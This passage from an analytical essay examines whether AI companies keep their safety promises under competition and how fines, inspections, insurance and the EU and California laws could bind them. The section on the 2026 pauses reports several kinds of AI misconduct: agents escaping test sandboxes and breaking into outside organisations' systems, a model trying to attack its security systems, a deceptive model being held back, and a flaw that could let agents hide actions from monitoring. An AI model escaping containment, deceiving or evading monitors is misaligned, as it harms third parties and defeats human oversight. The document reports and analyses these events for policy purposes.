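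The company also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and it kept its ASL-3 protections. The new policy therefore removed a promise about future models without lowering the safeguards on any existing one. This is strong evidence that a company cannot hold itself to its own promises, and moderate evidence that competition makes companies less careful.

Supporters of the change can fairly reply that the old policy always allowed for revision and warned that Anthropic might relax its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. They can also argue that the new rules let the company be more candid. Under the old rules, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to spend heavily or stop, which gave it a reason to see ambiguity. Now it must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, but what it admits has fewer automatic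 consequences. If it goes ahead largely because other developers pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

Anthropic still controls its own constraints. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* reports that Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate, but any company has that freedom without a policy. The July 2026 text was the ninth version in under three years, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Such frequent revision means that a promise holds only as long as the company still agrees with it, though revising often may be sensible in a field that moves this fast.

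### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI prepared for the same problem ten months earlier in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. The company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model, and also during development of a Critical one. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

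The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework added a clause that lets the company lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when the framework came out.

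Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's scored 8 when a rival released an equally dangerous model with safeguards that scored 2. The clause would let OpenAI lower its safeguards to 3 if it judged the extra risk small compared with the risk its rival had already created. If every company adopted the same clause, the least careful one would determine how far the others could lower their safeguards. This could happen without any company intending it, and the others could still truthfully say they were safer than the least careful company.

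OpenAI's clause is weaker evidence of safety erosion than Anthropic's change, because it permits a reduction in safeguards but does not record one. OpenAI's stated reason also concerns risk rather than sales, since its safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous system has been released. Requiring OpenAI to announce any adjustment is a merit, because a company with an absolute promise might break it quietly. Still, the clause shows that OpenAI expected its standards to depend in part on its rivals' conduct.

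Critics had other complaints about the 2025 framework, but the evidence for those is weaker. OpenAI stopped treating political persuasion as a danger that the framework tracks, which Fortune described as a move from mandatory testing to voluntary consideration. The company explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies covered it. That definition may be too narrow, but it explains the change without competition being the reason. The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in March 2023. If shorter reviews missed more dangers, this would be the most direct evidence of erosion on this list. OpenAI says that it now releases models more often and needs automated tests that can keep up. Automation could make a short review as good as a long one, but checking this would require comparing what each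 kind of review had missed.

### Promises made to governments

Companies have also made joint promises to governments. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine more companies had joined by summer 2024.

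In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) drew up a scoring scheme for the eight commitments and applied it to the sixteen companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

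These scores measure what companies disclose, so a zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unguarded. It may have good defences and keep them secret so that thieves can't learn about them. But the public cannot distinguish a silent company that kept its word from one that did nothing, and a promise that nobody can check puts little pressure on the company that made it. The scores also varied widely, and OpenAI scored highest despite being among the fiercest competitors, which is evidence against the theory that competition lowers every company's standards equally.

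At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in older dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%.

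Those grades measure what the frameworks contain, not whether companies follow them, and a framework could score badly because the standards of nuclear engineering don't suit software. The Seoul process did get companies to publish frameworks, which was the part of the promise that was easiest to keep and check. The promise not to build was harder to keep. Anthropic signed it, but its third policy leaves room to build in the situation where it promised not to, if a careless competitor is close, and no government can penalise it for doing so.

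### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later found signs of other unauthorised activity by its agents, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations.

OpenAI responded with measures that put it at a competitive disadvantage. It stopped running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let those jobs resume one by one. It paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it delayed its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring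 requires roughly 20% of the computing power of the work it covers.

A second slowdown concerned Astra, a model that was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Astra having reached the Critical level in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had committed before to slowing one of its own models for that reason. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

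This was the first real test of the framework's strictest rule, which requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra but continued some training and testing under the tightest controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. Some evidence for this came from tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

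OpenAI also had to decide what "sufficient" meant. In 2025 it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it. OpenAI was thus developing new safety requirements in the same weeks it had to meet them. The result may have been sound, but a company that sets its own safety requirements and judges whether it meets them has many chances to be lenient with itself, even if everyone involved is honest.

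In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents attack its defences. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents escaped from their sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training after 11 days.

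| What OpenAI did | What came before | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August |
| Slowed Astra | Tests that could not rule out Critical hacking ability | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient on 1 September |
| Paused training of its most capable models | A research model's access to the internet | OpenAI resumed on 1 October |
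| Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | OpenAI still cited it as an example of restraint on 18 November |

Anthropic had a similar summer. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It took these steps even though it had dropped its promise to pause six months earlier.

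Competing AI companies do, therefore, sometimes slow down voluntarily. But most of these episodes followed an incident, and an incident changes a company's own interests. Another break-in would have brought OpenAI more blame and more attention from the authorities, so a two-week delay could have served even a selfish company's interests. The pauses don't show what a company would do if a delay meant losing a year's lead and the danger fell mainly on other people.

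Sceptics have a harder time explaining why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a deceptive model. No outside victim had forced the company to act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and then before it is released to the public. Some of the motive was surely commercial, since customers don't want a deceptive model. But the company could have released it with a warning, as software companies often do with flawed products, and chose not to.

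The pauses may also have been short because engineers fixed the problem quickly. Outsiders can only partly check this. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the repairs. Training had by then been running for three weeks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, another model that it rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI decided for itself whether it was too soon to release the model,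 though the release could do a lot of good. The company's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This could make later promises much easier to check, but these commitments are also voluntary, so either company could withdraw them.

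### Why leaders who ask for rules keep racing

Amodei's essay also called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic could not commit to either step on its own, because both require others to take part. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and Musk posted that "Dario is right". All three continued to run companies that compete to build the most capable model.

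A collective-action problem would produce this behaviour, though it also looks like hypocrisy. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators. OpenAI has moved towards the same position. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI has proposed that developers be required to show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability, so that cautious companies do not lose commercially. It cited its September pause as an example of restraint that had made it lose ground. It also said it would rather give up superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than risk losing control of it.

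The argument excuses too much, because every company can consider itself the responsible one that must stay in front. If they all do, they race just as hard as companies that care only about profit. Anthropic's case for continuing depends on the belief that someone worse would take its place, but its competitors can likewise believe that Anthropic would be worse than they are. None of them can easily test such a belief, and each has a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to hold it.

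The pauses also show the limits of the argument that a lone company can achieve nothing by stopping. OpenAI stopped in August because its own test environments were leaking, and it could repair those without anyone's cooperation. It could not fix a danger that comes from the general advance of AI on its own. So a company can be sincere both in fixing its own faults alone and in asking for a law to cover the rest.

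A less charitable reading is that companies risk nothing by calling for regulation while Congress is unlikely to act. The calls make a company look responsible and shift the blame for the race to the government. Executives' statements cannot settle which reading is right, since a sincere executive and a cynical one would say the same things. How they respond to an actual bill would be better evidence, particularly if it would burden their own company more than its rivals.

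### The missing comparison

To know how much competition has reduced AI companies' care about safety, researchers would have to observe the same companies without rivals. They can't make the before-and-after comparison that Rose could make with the airlines, because every frontier developer has rivals and all the public policies date from a period of intense rivalry.

The published record is also selective, since companies announce the pauses they take but have no reason to disclose pauses that their engineers requested and did not get. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October. The most useful evidence would be internal records of requests for more testing time and the answers to them, release dates that managers moved after a rival's launch, and overruled warnings. A few employees may know these things, and a court or an investigator with legal powers could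 demand the records. Without such records, an outsider who sees a company release a model after six weeks of tests cannot tell whether it would have tested for six months if it had no competitors.

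## How binding rules change a firm's choice, and when they fail

A law that requires six months of testing applies equally to a company that would have tested for six weeks and to one that would have tested for a year. Legislators can therefore set a minimum without knowing how much competition has made each company less careful. But they need to know whether companies will obey, and whether obeying does enough good to justify the burden.

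### Duty, detection and sanction

A binding rule needs a duty, a way to detect breaches, and a sanction. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) lists a case in which the sanction was long missing. A vice-president of a Denver electroplating firm let zinc, cadmium and other metals run into the city's sewers. The duty was clear, and officials detected the breaches and sent 56 warnings in ten years. But the warnings carried no penalty, and the discharges continued. The case ended with a 12-month sentence.

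Economists put detection and sanction into one condition, an approach that goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). As a first approximation, according to Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, what deters an offender is the probability of punishment times its size, so a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction counts as $100. A firm that cares only about money will comply when

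p × F > G

where p is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes a breach, F is the penalty, and G is what the firm gains by the breach. There is some evidence that managers do think this way. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* describes a survey that put hypothetical fines to environmental managers at businesses covered by the US Clean Water Act. They reacted as strongly to a more likely fine as to a larger one, as the formula predicts, though a real fine might affect them differently.

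### How large a fine has to be

In the example of two firms racing for a prize of 100, going Fast gains a firm 20 whatever its rival does, so an expected penalty above 20 makes Careful the better choice. With an expected penalty of 25, a firm that goes Fast while its rival is Careful expects 45 instead of 70, which is less than the 50 it would get by being Careful. If its rival is Fast, it expects 5 from going Fast and 10 from being Careful. Both firms therefore choose Careful and get 50 each, up from 30, and neither pays the penalty.

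The fine must be larger if the regulator misses most breaches.

| Chance that the regulator catches a breach | The fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20 |
| 50% | 40 |
| 10% | 200 |
| 1% | 2,000 |

At a 10% chance of detection, the fine has to exceed 200, twice the prize. A firm whose only asset is the prize can pay at most 100, so its expected penalty is at most 10, half of what is needed. In the model in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a fine cannot exceed the offender's wealth, so the law deters too little if the harm exceeds that wealth. A fixed statutory cap on fines creates a similar problem, which gets worse as the prize grows.

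Detection rates can be very low. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety in the United States, is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and has the resources to visit fewer than 1% of them, according to *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a post on the blog Conversable Economist. A regulator of frontier AI could visit every company, since there would be only a handful, but it would find it much harder to notice a breach inside a company that runs many experiments at once and understands them better than any inspector.

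Penalties have to rise with the seriousness of the breach, so making them all enormous would not solve this problem. Stigler observes that a thief who would lose his hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000. An AI company that faced the same ruinous fine for filing a report late as for releasing a dangerous model would have little left to lose by releasing the model once it had missed the deadline.

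### Why advocates want more than fines

Inspection raises the chance of detection. If that chance rises from 10% to 50%, the necessary fine falls from 200 to 40, which the firm could pay if it won the prize.

Prior approval, which Hinton admires in drug regulation, goes further by requiring a company to produce evidence of safety before it may sell anything. A regulator can also detect a breach easily, because a company can hardly release a popular model in secret. But approval before release comes too late for dangers that arise earlier, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. To prevent that, a regulator would need authority over training and internal testing, where breaches are much harder to detect.

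A stop order, such as Jacobs and her colleagues propose for emergencies, takes away what the firm gained by the breach, but this may not be enough to deter it. Suppose the regulator catches a Fast firm half the time, early on, and makes it wait until its rival catches up. The firm gains 20 if it isn't caught and loses nothing if it is, so it will still take the chance. To deter the firm, the order must leave it worse off than if it had been careful, or come with a fine. Even if it deters no one, a stop order can prevent harm, which matters most when no fine could repair the damage.

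### Assurance about rivals

A penalty is meant to deter a firm that wants to go Fast, but some firms would rather be Careful and go Fast only because they expect others to. Suppose a firm that goes Fast while its rival is Careful loses 25 because customers and staff notice and leave. If both are Fast, neither stands out, so neither takes this loss. Going Fast alone now yields 45 instead of 70. That is less than the 50 each firm gets when both are Careful, so each firm prefers to be Careful if the other is. But if the other is Fast, a firm still gets 30 by going Fast and only 10 by being Careful.

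Each firm's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, a firm will be Careful only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will be. If each is only 60% sure, both go Fast and get 30, though both would prefer the outcome that gives them 50. By credibly inspecting one firm, a regulator can raise the other's confidence enough to change its choice without threatening it.

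Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies already make some precautions depend on what competitors do. An enforced common standard would help satisfy Anthropic's condition for a delay and make OpenAI's clause about rivals less likely to apply, at least to the extent that the law covered their competitors.

Thornton and colleagues looked for this effect in practice by telephoning officials at 233 industrial facilities, in industries where the US Environmental Protection Agency had recently won a heavy penalty. Only 42% recognised that case, but 89% could recall some penalty against another firm, and 63% said that such news had led them to take some action. Most already complied for other reasons, and the researchers concluded that the news mainly reminded firms to check their routines and reassured them that compliance wasn't foolish. They cite Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls in the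 Second World War. He thought that 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would comply as long as the government caught and punished the 5%.

The officials who answered the survey were responsible for their firms' compliance, so they had a reason to describe it favourably, and the researchers do not call the survey a rigorous test. Still, assurance ought to matter more in frontier AI than in electroplating, because the few companies at the frontier follow each other's releases closely and would all hear of a penalty.

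### What inspections have achieved

It is hard to tell whether inspections improve safety. Inspectors tend to go where accidents have happened, so the workplaces they visit look more dangerous than the rest. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector comes.

Between 1996 and 2006, California chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which let researchers avoid both problems. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 uninspected ones matched by industry, region and size. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than the firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms record injuries more fully, which can look like a rise in injuries.

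The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison group, and the cost of their injuries fell by 26%. The true effects could be much smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence intervals run from about 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

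The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or put firms out of business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had disappeared, against 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employment and payroll were, if anything, slightly higher at the inspected firms. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but its margin of error ranged from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise, so the study could have missed a real drop in sales.

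The US Department of Labor rated the Californian study's causal evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which California had drawn the names, so they had to assemble a comparison group themselves. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, the same three economists (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later studied a federal programme that also assigned some inspections at random, and found that an inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years. That is close to the Californian result, which makes it unlikely that the earlier comparison group was badly chosen.

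In *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, Li and Singleton (2017) compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put a workplace on OSHA's priority list. They estimated that an inspection reduced the more serious injuries by about 20%. But they also wrote that most earlier studies had found little or no effect, and that in their study the costs of inspection and compliance offset the gains. They mention two explanations for the weak results: penalties may be too low, or the standards may have little to do with how accidents happen. Higher fines would fix only the first problem.

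Inspecting more often can also achieve little. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at a group of plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. Those plants complied only slightly more. The regulator's staff had already been concentrating on the plants they expected to be dirtiest, some of which might get ten visits a year, and the random visits found fewer extreme offenders. In the paper's model, an inspection chosen by staff reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. An AI regulator would hardly need to choose among companies, but it would need staff who could guess well which models and experiments to examine.

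Publicity can help a regulator with few inspectors improve compliance. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about serious violations. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found that a single release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 additional inspections would have. Violations at workplaces within about three miles fell by 73%, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Employers seem to have feared their workers' reaction more than their customers'. AI companies also depend on staff who could leave, so publicizing violations might improve their compliance too, though less so at a company whose employees saw nothing wrong with the violations.

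All these studies concern hazards that officials already understood. A factory inspector knows what a missing machine guard looks like, and workers get hurt often enough for researchers to measure whether injuries fall. The evidence applies best to similar faults in AI companies, such as a badly sealed test environment or an unreported incident. It is weak evidence that inspectors could recognise a new kind of danger in a model.

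### Voluntary promises with a penalty attached

A government could also let companies decide whether to make a safety promise, and punish only those that made one and broke it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tests this idea in a model of two developers racing for a large prize. A developer that skips precautions moves *s* times as fast as a safe one, but if it wins, a disaster may wipe out everything it gained. Over many races, developers copy whichever strategies have earned the most.

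The model has three zones, depending on the chance of disaster. With s at 1.5, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones when the chance is below 1 − 1/s, or 33%. When it is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%, developers choose safety without any rule. Between those figures, they would do better if both were safe, but they drift into being unsafe. Under the model, intervention is warranted only in this middle zone.

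If a regulator punishes every unsafe developer, it helps in the middle zone but also discourages developers from moving fast in the low-risk zone, where speed was worthwhile. The regulator could avoid this by measuring the risk first, but nobody can do that reliably for a new technology. Under the voluntary scheme, the two developers can agree to be safe. If one agrees and then cheats, a rival or an institution punishes it by slowing it down, but a developer that openly refuses to agree is not punished. When the risk was low, most developers refused and moved fast. In the middle zone, the scheme produced more safety than punishment alone, particularly when punishment was not very effective.

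The scheme worked in the model because many cautious developers acted safely only towards a partner that had also committed, and raced against anyone else. A developer that refused to commit therefore could not easily beat a careful rival. The scheme needs both the sanction and this readiness to retaliate, but the companies' promises to the White House and at Seoul carried no legal penalty.

However, the model is a poor guide to risks that fall on the public. It assumes that a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's winnings but does not harm outsiders. A race with a 30% chance of disaster can therefore count as low-risk, because an unsafe developer has a 70% chance of keeping gains that come 1.5 times as fast, so its expected payoff is 5% higher than a safe developer's. Counting bystanders' losses would shrink the range of cases in which haste is worthwhile, but a developer could still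 refuse the commitment. A voluntary scheme with real penalties is a good way for companies to restrain each other, but it does not give outsiders a say.

### Rivals abroad

Even an honest and independent regulator can do harm by enforcing the wrong rule, or by enforcing a good one on only some competitors. China is the usual example of a competitor outside the rule's reach. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that international agreements on AI safety will never bind illiberal countries, which will use the time to catch up or move ahead. They expect states to cheat when their security is at stake. Checking compliance would require access to models, data and code that neither companies nor governments are likely to grant. Their objection is stronger against a national law, because other countries have not even promised to follow it.

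In the two-firm example, the disagreement depends on how much a home victory is worth to the country. Suppose the home firm must be Careful while the foreign firm goes Fast. Compared with both going Fast, this cuts the chance of disaster from 20% to 10% and the expected loss to outsiders from 200 to 100. But it also cuts the home firm's chance of winning from 50% to 20% and its expected payoff from 30 to 10. The country gains 100 in safety, if it counts all the outsiders, and loses 20 in profit. This net gain of 80 outweighs the 30-percentage-point drop in the chance of a home victory unless that victory is worth more than about 267 to the country, on top of the firm's own prize. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be a calamity will put the value above that, while someone who mainly fears the technology itself will put it far below.

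McBride and Thierer describe the United States as the clear leader, which gives supporters of regulation a good reply. If an American company's closest competitors are also American, much of the pressure on it comes from firms that American law can reach. A government can also apply its rules to foreign models sold in its market, and some precautions, such as protecting model weights from theft, hinder foreign rivals too. But such rules don't reach a foreign military laboratory or a company that is content to sell elsewhere. The objection is stronger when the foreign competitor is closer and the rule causes more delay, so it counts heavily against a long halt by one country and only slightly against requiring incident reports.

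### The burden on smaller companies

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A team of lawyers and testers that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion and 40% at one that earns $50 million. Han and colleagues mention the worry that heavy regulation will keep start-ups out and leave a few big companies in control. The Nevada editors suspected the industry of wanting this outcome, and their concern would have some merit even if no company had influenced the rules.

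Legislators can meet most of the objection by placing the heaviest duties only on developers of the most capable models, who must already spend vast sums on computing power. That protects a start-up that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model, but not a company that hopes to become the next frontier developer, which will face the full cost of compliance just as it begins to catch up. McBride and Thierer also expect the cost of training advanced models to fall quickly. If it does, smaller companies may be able to build dangerous systems, and an exemption based on size would spare them the heaviest duties.

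A barrier to new competitors may even improve safety, since a race with fewer firms can be less dangerous in Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' model. But customers would probably pay more, and the externality would remain. Regulators who accept a more concentrated industry for safety should at least count the concentration as a drawback.

### Mistakes and ageing rules

Officials who write a rule early know little about the technology, and those who wait may find it too entrenched to change. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Han and colleagues cite it as a reason a regulator cannot simply measure the risk and set the right penalty. Legal standards can also spread mistakes from one company to all of them. If the law requires a bad safety test, every company relies on it, and money that could have gone into a better test is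 spent on passing this one.

Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposes letting standards develop along with the technology, as mobile-phone standards did from 1G to 5G. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a phone maker wants to follow the common standard, since a phone that can't connect is useless, whereas a company may profit by ignoring a safety standard. Brookings' American examples are better. The electricity industry's reliability body develops policies to prevent blackouts under a federal agency's supervision, and parts of finance have a similar arrangement. This lets the people who know the most draft the rules, but they also have the most to gain from a weak draft, which makes capture a danger.

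The kind of duty matters too. Some OSHA rules specify equipment, such as a machine guard, and others set a result, such as a limit on chemical exposure. A law that required a specific sandbox design could be out of date within a year. A duty to keep AI agents under test from reaching outside systems would last much longer and let the company choose its own method. But someone must be able to measure the result. Measuring escapes from a sandbox is fairly practical, but measuring an AI's ability to help make a biological weapon is much harder, as Anthropic found.

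### The cost of delay

A safety review that holds back a useful system harms people who would have benefited from it, and they may never know. McBride and Thierer point to better health care, faster science and stronger cyber defences as benefits. If a review had kept GPT-6 Cyber from OpenAI's researchers for three months, the Firefox flaws they found with it would probably have remained open to attackers for longer.

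Regulators do not have to eliminate every risk. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, the ideal fine equals the harm, so people go ahead when they gain more than others lose. A similar comparison applies to delay. If a new system would save 100 lives a month, 300 people would die during a three-month review whom the system would have saved. The review is still worthwhile if it lowers by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would kill more than 30,000 people. For a new kind of model, officials may have only a rough idea of how many lives the system would save or how much the review would reduce the risk.

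Regulators also have reason to worry more about approving a dangerous system than about blocking a useful one. Victims of an accident can blame the agency that approved the system, but people who went without a useful one seldom know whom to blame. Stigler made a similar observation half a century ago, writing that enforcement agencies do not fully take into account the costs they impose on the people they regulate. Their annual reports list inspections and settled cases but don't measure whether these were worth the money. An honest regulator can therefore be too slow, just as an honest company can be too fast, because much of the loss falls on others.

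Legislators can reduce this bias by setting deadlines for reviews and making the agency publish its estimate of what would be lost through a delay. Access can also come in stages, as it did with GPT-6 Cyber. These measures will not satisfy someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is negligible, because they would see almost any delay as a waste. For anyone else, the possible benefits are a reason to keep reviews short and confine them to the most dangerous systems.

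### Liability and insurance as alternatives

If courts made companies pay for all the harm they caused, officials might not need to write safety standards at all. Polinsky and Shavell explain that under strict liability, which applies whether or not the company was careless, the state needs to know only how much harm was done. The company, which knows its own technology best, decides which precautions are worth taking. In the two-firm example, a firm that went Fast would then face a 10% risk of paying outsiders 1,000, and this expected loss of 100 far exceeds the gain of 20.

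But suppose the firm has only 150 left after a disaster. Its expected payment is then 15, and going Fast is again more profitable. The firm would need to have more than 200 for liability to deter it, just as a fine with a 10% chance of detection would have to exceed 200. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it is too poor to pay for the harm it does. Large AI companies can pay for ordinary accidents, but the catastrophes that most worry advocates of regulation could cost more than any company is worth.

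Victims must also know whom to sue. Polinsky and Shavell think private suits work well when victims naturally know who is responsible, and that public enforcement is often better when finding out takes effort. Some of the organisations that OpenAI told about its agents' unauthorised activity may not have known until then that they had any reason to sue.

Compulsory insurance would solve part of the problem, because a company pays the premium before any disaster. An insurer that covered the full 1,000 and could tell a Fast firm from a Careful one would have to charge the Fast firm at least 100, and the firm would slow down. An insurer that could not tell them apart would charge both the same. Going Fast would then cost nothing extra, and the policy would remove any fear of liability the firm still had. Economists call this moral hazard. A low limit on the cover also weakens the incentive.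 If the policy pays at most 150, going Fast adds only about 15 to the premium, which is less than the firm gains by it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can inspect a client, charge it more for bad practice, refuse to cover it, or pay for safety research. They have done all this in some industries. In others they have set prices too low to win business, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Trout expects insurance to do the most good for catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because the market gives companies little reason to prevent those and people are bad at judging rare disasters.

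Trout does not expect such insurance to appear by itself in frontier AI. He favours a narrow legal mandate that covers catastrophic risks but not routine ones. Ideally, the few major developers would jointly own a single specialised insurer that covered them all. Each would then share the cost of the others' disasters and have a reason to want the others monitored. A company could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone, since it would only be promising to pay itself.

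Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he states that it did not fund the research. His case for insurance is plausible, but he does not compare it in depth with licensing or direct supervision, so he does not show that insurance would work better than either. Insurance would also still require a public regulator to decide how much cover each developer must buy, check that the insurer could pay, and stop developers that have no insurance.

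## How far current and proposed AI rules bind

By 4 December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws that put safety duties on frontier AI developers. The US federal government had voluntary arrangements and many proposals, but no such law. The consequences for a company that neglects its precautions therefore depend on where it does business, and in some places the company decides what those precautions are.

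### The laws already passed

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. It covers general-purpose models, whose providers must all document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The law gives them some choice of precautions, since they can follow an official Code of Practice or, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, comply with its three chapters in some other way.

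The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order corrections, and it has set up a channel for whistleblowers. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

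California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its precautions and its protection of model weights. But the law doesn't set these thresholds. *SB53 APCP Analysis July 2025* (2025), a legislative analysis written before the bill passed, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans".

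SB 53 makes a company's voluntary commitments binding, but only while they remain in its framework. The company may materially change the framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did from its own policy in February 2026, without breaking the law.

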